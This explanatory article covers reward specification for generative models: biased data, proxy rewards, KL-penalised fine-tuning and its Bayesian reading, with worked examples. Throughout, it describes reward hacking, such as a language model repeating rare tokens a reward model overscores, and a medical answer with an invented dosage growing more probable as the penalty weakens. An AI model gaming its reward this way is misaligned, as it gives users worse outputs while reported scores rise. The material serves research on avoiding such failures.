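# Specifying rewards for generative models when the data are biased and the true objective is hard to write down

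## What are a generative model, a reward and a reference model?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as sentences, images, melodies or the strings of characters chemists use to represent molecules. Engineers can train it to imitate the examples, or they can score its output and adjust the model to raise the scores. Imitation reproduces flaws in the examples, and a score rarely captures everything its author wanted, so many systems combine the two. Engineers first train the model on data, then adjust it to raise its score while limiting how far it moves from the version trained on data.

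### Distributions and samples

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. A model of four-note tunes, for example, assigns every possible tune a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. There are too many possible images or paragraphs to list, so a neural network computes the probabilities from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The model generates an output by sampling, which means drawing one at random so that more probable outputs come up more often. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as bringing this distribution close to the unknown one that produced the data, using only a finite set of examples.

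The standard way to do that is likelihood training. For each example in the dataset, the training program computes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, then changes the parameters slightly to raise the average of these logarithms. An example with probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7 to the total and one with probability 0.001 contributes −6.9, so the largest gains come from examples to which the model had assigned very low probability. The procedure includes every example in the dataset without testing whether it is any good.

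Language models sample one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula behind this, which writes the probability of a whole text as a product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model takes in the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. A model can generate melodies note by note in the same way. Because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, anyone who can run the model can calculate exactly how likely it was to write a given sentence.

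Diffusion models instead learn to remove noise. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), they underlie the best current generators of images, audio and video. During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to an example until no trace of the original remains, and a neural network learns to reverse this process step by step. To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise over many steps. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later.

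### Rewards and what they stand for

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It needs no examples to copy. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert introduces this with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the heater switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the agent learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

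When reinforcement learning is applied to a generative model, the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, an output is the action, and the output's score is the reward. The training program samples several outputs, scores them, makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, and repeats. The model learns from its own samples, so it can arrive at outputs that no dataset contains.

Some methods treat each step of generation as a separate action. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) treats each next token as an action and everything generated so far as the situation. With diffusion models, each noise-removing step can be an action. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation, explains that this is done because the probability of a finished sample is intractable, while the probability of a single step has an exact formula. Training can therefore adjust every step, even though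 only the final, clean sample receives a reward.

All this is useful only as far as the score tracks the true objective, which is what the designers want from the outputs, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. This standard is demanding, because a reward that agrees with its designers on nearly every pair of answers is still misspecified if it places one long, empty answer above a short, correct one.

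A hand-written reward is a formula that a person wrote. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker, whose formula rewards survival and forward movement and penalises control effort. A learned reward comes from a second model, called a reward model. Engineers train it on human judgements, most often choices between two answers to the same prompt, and it then assigns a single number to any new answer. Some systems use judgements from another AI model instead.

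A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks correctness. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the checker runs the code on test cases. People also write these checkers by hand, but unlike with other hand-written rewards, the task itself determines what counts as correct.

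The literature is divided on how far a verifiable reward can be treated as the true objective. Lambert considers models in domains with verifiable rewards robust to over-optimisation, his term for pushing a reward up past the point where it helps. Wang and colleagues object that the checker covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation. The checker is close to perfect for a user who wants only the number 77, but it is only a proxy for what a user wants if they need a proof.

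Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. In one of Lambert's examples, a language model repeats rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them highly. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their goal.

Researchers have defined reward hacking in more than one way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is so strong that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and so cannot distinguish better policies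 from worse ones.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) judges reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the task. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true objective is short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving. High average speed normally goes with short commutes, so it is a reasonable proxy. But a policy that optimises speed is hacking the proxy if it gets less true reward than human drivers do.

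### The reference model and KL divergence

The reference model is a frozen copy of the generative model from before reinforcement learning. During training, engineers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from this copy. The penalty weight, β, sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

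The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions P and Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each output x, weighting each output by how often P produces it. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is sometimes called the "KL distance", although it is not a true distance because swapping the two distributions generally changes its value.

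A small case makes the difference visible. Suppose that a reference model writes half its melodies in major keys and half in minor keys, and that after training on some reward the new model writes 90% in major and 10% in minor. With natural logarithms, the two directions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \text{model}) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{reference}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

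The first of these is the forward KL and the second the reverse KL. At 90% they are still fairly close. They part company as the minor keys disappear:

| Model's split, major / minor | Forward KL (reference ‖ model) | Reverse KL (model ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

A model that stops writing in minor keys altogether has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of only 0.69. If instead the reference model writes only in major keys and the new model writes half its melodies in minor, the forward KL is 0.69 and the reverse KL is infinite. The forward KL penalizes a model for leaving out what the reference produces, and the reverse KL penalizes it for producing what the reference would almost never produce.

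The two directions also need different samples. To estimate the reverse KL, the training program samples outputs from the model being trained and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the model and the reference assign to them. The reverse KL penalty is convenient because reinforcement learning already generates these outputs, and Lambert describes it as the most common choice. The forward KL requires samples from the reference model or from the data.

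Likelihood training minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. Lai and colleagues show that this KL equals the negative of the average log-probability that likelihood training maximises, plus a term that depends only on the data, so raising the average log-probability lowers the KL. A model trained on likelihood therefore has to give some probability to everything in its dataset, including the bad examples.

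### Three meanings of "biased data"

How much that matters depends on what is wrong with the data, and "biased" covers at least three different complaints.

The data may be an unrepresentative sample, which is what statisticians often mean by "biased". Somebody who wants a model of European folk song but collects all the scores in one Irish county will get a model of that county's songs. The data ought to match a particular population, and the remedy is to collect more widely or to give the under-represented part more weight.

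Data can also contain things that nobody wants a model to reproduce, such as insults, false statements or faulty code. The sample may still accurately represent its source. In that case, collecting more data from the same source would not reduce the share of unwanted content, so somebody has to decide what to remove.

The hardest case is data that accurately describe an unfair world. If most engineers in a country have been men, accurate text about that country will mostly call engineers "he". The sampling is sound, and an editor might find no sentence to remove. A model that writes "he" for an unnamed engineer nine times in ten may be reproducing a true frequency. We can't use statistics from the dataset to decide whether it should do so, because that depends on the true objective.

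A single corpus can have all three at once. Likelihood training treats them the same way because it compares the model only with the dataset. To correct any of them, designers need information from outside the dataset, and a reward is one way to supply it. But a reward is itself a proxy and can be hacked.

Jaques and colleagues wrote in 2017 that designing a suitable reward is difficult and that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". They added that data alone can also be insufficient, either because the data contain biases or because likelihood training offers no direct way to impose a rule of the domain, such as the constraints that decide whether a string of characters describes a possible molecule. They proposed rewarding a network for following written rules while penalising its divergence from a frozen copy trained on data, in order to use both sources "without relying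 on either as a perfect metric of task success".

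## Why is neither the data nor a written reward enough on its own?

### What likelihood training picks up

Jaques and colleagues cited an experiment on word embeddings as evidence that data contain biases. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes it from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) searched a widely used set of embeddings for the prejudices that psychologists find in people. The set had 300 numbers per word, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

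The psychologists' instrument is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair one idea with another. People pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with them. In place of reaction time, Caliskan and colleagues used the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones, they computed:

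$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

They averaged this score over flower names, subtracted the average over insect names, and divided the result by the standard deviation across all the names. Psychologists conventionally treat an effect size of 0.8 as large.

| Association | Effect in people | Effect in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
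| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since one describes people and the other describes words, but Caliskan and colleagues found every association they tested for. They also found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women among its American workers. The embeddings had acquired a harmless liking for flowers, a prejudice about names and an accurate fact about the labour market in the same way, and nothing in the numbers shows which is which.

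Embeddings do not generate anything, so showing that biased data leads to biased output requires separate evidence. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) provided some for images in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, then counted how often each gender appeared with particular categories in the captions. A linear fit based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

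Finished language models follow real frequencies less closely. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million worker profiles, invented by four models for 41 American occupations, with official labour statistics. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, whereas the real occupations are much more mixed on average. In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one. Women make up 15% of American engineers but 78% of the engineers that Gemini 2.5 invented, which fits reports of diversity-oriented tuning in that model.

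Labour statistics don't describe the training text, so some of this gap may come from how people write about engineers. But developers' choices after the first stage of training also matter. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in them looked white, but Google's model produced more women and OpenAI's more men. Much of a model's initial behaviour comes from likelihood training, and later corrections can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or overshoot.

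### Rules that apply to a whole output

A model can also fail to learn a rule that every training example follows. Jaques and colleagues describe networks that generate text with correct spelling and nearly correct grammar, but the topic changes so quickly that the text makes no sense. Networks of the same type that generate melodies produce ones that wander without a theme.

A next-token model could in principle keep to a theme, because any distribution over sequences, even one that contains only well-structured melodies, can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. This is hard to learn because training scores one token at a time. For example, strings that represent molecules must close every bracket they open. A 50-symbol string with one bracket missing scores nearly perfectly symbol by symbol, but it describes no molecule. If a model breaks a rule at 1% of its steps, independently,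 only about 60% of its 50-symbol strings will be valid, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

Scoring by token can also teach a model a shortcut instead of the rule. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) studied a task in which several paths lead away from a starting point and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires a choice, and making it requires looking ahead to where each path ends. During training, however, the model is given the correct path so far and predicts the next point. From the second point onwards, it can do this by reading off the neighbour of the last point it was given, so it does well on almost every step but fails to learn how to choose a path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

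They blame the training objective rather than the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) supports this view with a model that reliably solved the path task after being trained to predict tokens from both earlier and later parts of the sequence.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to tasks with many good answers. In one, the model must name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But the parent comes last in the string, where the model can look it up from the siblings, so training doesn't encourage it to pick the parent first. Instead, it has to learn pair by pair which children go together. The theme of a melody is similar, since a composer may choose it before the first note even though it doesn't appear in any single note.

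These are small artificial puzzles, and ordinary language may be redundant enough for next-token prediction to work well on it. They show that the training signal can vanish at the step where planning is needed, but not how much this worsens the performance of a large model trained on varied text.

### When experts write the reward

A correctly written reward could supply the signal that next-token training lacks, because it can score the finished output. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts write rewards. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

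In the main study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, each had an hour to work on a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

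A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct, because it is the same as the score, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants wrote something more elaborate, and 16 of the 30 final rewards (53%) failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid the best behaviour under the reward did not achieve the best score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid when the two were in opposite corners.

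In a study by Booth and colleagues, one participant assigned a reward of −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry only, −0.35 to being thirsty only and 1 to being neither. An agent that maximizes its total reward over time would respond to these numbers by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely, never eating, even though the numbers look reasonable as judgments of the four situations. The study traced most of the outright errors to participants judging how good each situation seemed, without considering how rewards add up. In the transcripts, 83% of participants ranked situations this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

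The participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computational experiment, the same four reward values produced 232,055 fed steps during training with one algorithm and 107 with another. Good results with one algorithm are therefore weak evidence that the reward itself is good.

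The study covers only one toy domain and an hour's work, but the participants' task was easy in other respects, because the true score was known and the whole reward consisted of four numbers. Someone who writes a reward for melodies has no such score to check it against. Learning the reward from people's choices also has a problem. In her talk *On Specification Data* (2025), Booth argued that the usual method relies on a mistaken assumption about how people express preferences.

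### The cost of a missing term

Even if the experts' reward is right about everything it mentions, it can do harm by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens.

In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes that people care about. True utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. An optimiser keeps changing the world to raise the proxy towards the highest value the limits allow.

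If this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as one is above its minimum, the optimiser can raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, so the process has not settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen for illustration, and no attribute allowed below zero, the arithmetic runs as follows:

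| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because the system began with too little revenue and engagement, then falls below where it started. The designers would see the proxy rise throughout.

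In this example the damage stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero. The main theorem concerns cases without this lower limit. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is true, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Under that condition, whichever attributes the designers mention, optimising the incomplete proxy will eventually take true utility below any given level, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

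The theorem assumes that optimisation continues to the limit and that attributes compete. The second assumption is often plausible for generated text, since a short answer has limited room for detail, caveats and a friendly tone. Experiments are needed to show whether training optimises far enough to do damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the optimiser keeps the unmentioned attributes at their starting values, because gains on a suitably built proxy are then real gains. They concede that this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the attributes. Their other remedy is to have people revise the proxy regularly as the situation changes. A penalty for moving away from a reference model is a crude version of the first remedy. It discourages changes of every kind, including those that nobody thought to list and some that would be improvements.

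### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A proxy reward can sometimes leave something out without harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no change that raises the proxy lowers the true value. If it rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1. Small differences in value can also matter. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is not safe if the third is worth 3, because cleaning the first two would then score higher than cleaning only the third but be worth less.

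The robot has only eight possible plans. A generative model has infinitely many, because it can mix outputs in any proportion, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Consider a good, a passable and a bad answer with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a proxy that gives them 1, 0.3 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. But if a model switches from always giving the passable answer to giving the good and bad answers half the time each, its average proxy reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while its average true reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

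Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. The argument is shortest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result:

1. Assume that two rewards, neither of them constant, never disagree about whether a change of policy is an improvement. They then share a best policy and a worst one.
2. Mix these two, playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected value under each reward climbs steadily from its minimum to its maximum.
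3. Any other policy therefore matches some mixture under the first reward, at λ = α, and some mixture under the second, at λ = β.
4. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Apart from constant rewards, then, the only unhackable proxy is one that orders every policy exactly as the true reward does. A longer argument extends the result to policies without memory, and to any set of such policies that contains some policy and all small variations of it. It therefore still holds for just the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or just those that are nearly deterministic.

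For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists except in one technical case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies this case and corrects the original theorem. The case arises when each policy is plotted as a point, based on how often it takes each action in each situation, and all the points lie on a single line. But training adjusts a model's probabilities continuously, so the result for finite lists offers little protection.

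Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even a change that training would never find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards can pass the less strict test from *Correlated Proxies*, which uses a comparison with a base policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit either the policies that training can reach or the amount of optimisation. They also recommend checking a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

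### When one source would be enough

A sceptic could argue that the data and the written reward fall short only because they are poorly made. On this view, a good enough reward would need no data to restrain it, and clean enough data would remove the need for a reward.

For tasks with checkable answers, the first half of this is largely right. With two of the four algorithms tested in Hungry Thirsty, the plain score was the best of 107 rewards, and the experts mostly made things worse by adding to it. When designers can write down the true objective and a model can learn from it, closeness to the data has no value in itself. Data still help at the start, because a model rewarded only for success can't learn from the reward until it first succeeds. Jaques and colleagues describe earlier translation systems that used data this way, as a starting point that reinforcement learning then overwrote,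 and point out that the approach assumes a complete reward.

Clean data would be enough if the aim were to match a population that can be sampled fairly, and if the model could learn all the rules the examples follow. For most other aims, someone has to decide what counts as clean, and that decision is a written criterion with the same weaknesses as a reward. For example, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scoring models developers use to filter training images rate pictures of some demographic groups as higher in quality than others.

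In matters of taste and style, neither data nor a written reward is enough on its own. Composers can write down many rules of harmony, and a program can check them, but a melody may obey them all and still be dull. Jaques and colleagues chose music because no known reward fully captures beauty, and models trained only on data produced poorly structured tunes.

Realism is a different problem because it can depend on the whole collection of outputs. Alvero and colleagues collected 51,300 faces from 27 image generators, using prompts that never mentioned looks, and had 550 people rate a sample of them alongside photographs of real people. The photographs averaged 3.10 on a seven-point scale, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. The generators also widened a racial gap. On one automated measure, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black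 faces in photographs and 0.61 above in generated images. Alvero and colleagues suggest that tuning models towards images people like is one likely cause, though their audit cannot separate its effect from those of training data and filtering.

Any one of these faces could belong to a real person, so a judge who scored them singly might find nothing wrong. The fault is in the proportions, and a reward for individual outputs cannot specify proportions. A model's average reward is

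$$\sum_x P(x)\, r(x),$$

which is highest when the model produces only the top-scoring outputs. Giving every face the same score does not help, because all proportions then earn the same reward. Data do contain information about proportions, even where some of those proportions are wrong.

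## What does a combined objective ask the model to do?

A combined objective takes account of proportions by subtracting the reverse KL penalty from the average reward:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $x$, $p_0(x)$ is the reference model's probability for it, $r(x)$ is the proxy reward and β is the penalty weight. β sets how much the average reward must rise to justify a given increase in the KL. At β = 1, a change that raises the KL by 0.5 improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5, while at β = 0.1 any gain above 0.05 is enough. For a model that answers prompts, the same calculation applies to each prompt separately.

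Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite the objective as the average of a single adjusted score:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[\,r(x) + \beta\log p_0(x) - \beta\log p(x)\,\big]$$

The second term in the brackets favours outputs that are likely under the reference model. The third, unlike an ordinary reward, lowers an output's score as the model produces it more often. It also gives a large bonus to outputs that the model almost never produces, so the best distribution gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce.

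### Deriving the best distribution

Suppose we could choose any distribution, whether or not a neural network could represent it. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the best one with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to one.

1. Add the term $\lambda\,(1 - \sum_x p(x))$ to $J(p)$, where λ is a number to determine later.

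2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of one output and set the result to zero:

$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

3. Solve for the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{\beta} - \frac{\lambda + \beta}{\beta}$$

4. Take the exponential of both sides. The last fraction is the same for every output, so it becomes a constant factor:

$$p(x) = p_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big) \times \text{constant}$$

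5. Choose the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

This is the tilted distribution, and it is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards in every direction. The derivation needs Z to be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. It also needs the model to produce only outputs that the reference model can produce, so if $p_0(x)$ is zero, $p^*(x)$ is zero too, however high the reward.

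Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Rewards affect $p^*$ only through their differences, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged, and two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. Doubling every reward has the same effect on $p^*$ as halving β. An output that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference model needs about 6.9β more reward to become equally likely, since ln 1000 ≈ 6.9.

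The same formula shows that maximising the objective amounts to imitating a target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Rearranging the definition of $p^*$ gives $r(x) = \beta\log\big(p^*(x)/p_0(x)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\left[\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

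The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so the only way to raise $J$ is to lower the KL from the model to the tilted distribution. This KL is different from the one in the penalty, which measures how far the model is from the reference model. The identity holds for every distribution $p$, so if a network cannot represent the tilted distribution exactly, $J$ is highest at whichever distribution it can represent that is closest to the tilted one in reverse KL.

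### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a medical question in three ways. The reference model gives a vague answer with probability 0.70, a correct but incomplete one with probability 0.25, and a long, detailed one with probability 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.75, gives the row for β = 1 below.

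| | Vague | Incomplete | Detailed | Average reward | Average true value if the detailed answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 0.08 |

At β = 1, the mixture has the highest objective value, ln 1.75 ≈ 0.56. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.35, with no penalty. Always giving the detailed answer earns a reward of 2, but the penalty of ln 20 ≈ 3.00 lowers its score to −1.00.

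Now suppose that all the scores are right and the detailed answer really is the best of the three. The average reward then equals the average true value, which rises from 0.35 to 1.91 as β falls. In this case, the penalty only keeps the model from giving its best answer more often.

Suppose instead that the detailed answer contains an invented dosage and is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 2. The probabilities in the table stay the same. The average true value first rises from 0.25 to 0.39, because the model gives fewer vague answers. It then falls to 0.08, while the average reward keeps rising.

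The objective is the same in both cases because it does not include the true value. The reference probability of 0.05 does not distinguish them either, since an answer may be rare because few people can write one that good or because most people recognize that it is bad and avoid writing it.

Under the formula, if the reward of one output is too high by ε, its odds against all the others combined are too high by a factor of exp(ε/β). With the correct score of 0, the detailed answer would have a probability of 0.035 at β = 1, and the error raises this to 0.21. At β = 0.25, the same error raises it from 0.003 to 0.91. A larger β reduces the effects of mistaken and correct scores by the same factor.

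### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence. It takes the probability assigned to each possibility beforehand (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to add up to one. Korbak and colleagues point out that the tilted distribution has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

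They make this literal by introducing an event whose probability, given an output, is the exponential of that output's reward. The reward must then be zero or negative, since no probability exceeds one. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted distribution at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. In the medical example, subtracting 2 from every score leaves the result unchanged and gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0, with evidence factors of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Lowering β to 0.5 squares these factors, as if the same evidence had come from two independent sources. Lowering it to 0.25 counts the evidence four times. But the reward model has scored each answer only once, and counting that score four times does not make it more reliable.

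A program can sample from the tilted distribution without reinforcement learning by using rejection sampling, a classical method restated in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025). The program draws outputs from the reference model and keeps each with probability $\exp((r(x) - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward. The kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. At β = 1 in the medical example, the program keeps 14% of the vague answers, 37% of the incomplete ones and all the detailed ones, which is about 24% of all samples. At β = 0.25 it keeps only 5% of all samples, so the method needs more draws for each output it keeps as β falls.

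Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A trained model may behave badly because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it, and these problems need different fixes. Fan describes another way to reach the same target, by sampling from the reference model and applying likelihood training with each example weighted by exp(reward/β).

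### Why reward alone collapses to a point

As β approaches zero, the evidence becomes infinitely strong and the prior stops mattering. The three probabilities in the medical example approach 0, 0 and 1. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse differs from reward hacking. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because any probability left on the second-best output lowers the average reward.

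If several outputs tie for the highest reward, then any mixture of them is optimal at β = 0. Dymetman shows that a small positive β makes the optimum unique. As β shrinks toward 0, this optimum approaches the reference model restricted to the tied outputs. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives this limit.

*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the argument by Korbak and colleagues, illustrates the collapse with an earlier experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. The reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many texts could earn the full reward with a single mention, but a model trained on this reward alone produced very little variety and repeated "Paris" as often as it could.

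Readers of the forum version disagreed about whether collapse is a fault in principle. One argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best, and that designers who want variety should write it into the reward. This reader said that staying close to web text felt like "more of a hack". Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex tasks, in which case staying close to existing data protects against optimising for bad feedback.

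The disagreement depends largely on whether the reward can be made complete. The first reader is right about a sum with one correct answer, because a model loses nothing by giving that answer every time. But a composer who asks for ten melodies wants ten different ones, and nobody has written a reward that specifies how different they should be. Korbak and colleagues add that even in translation, where a user may want only the best version, a full distribution helps measure the model's uncertainty.

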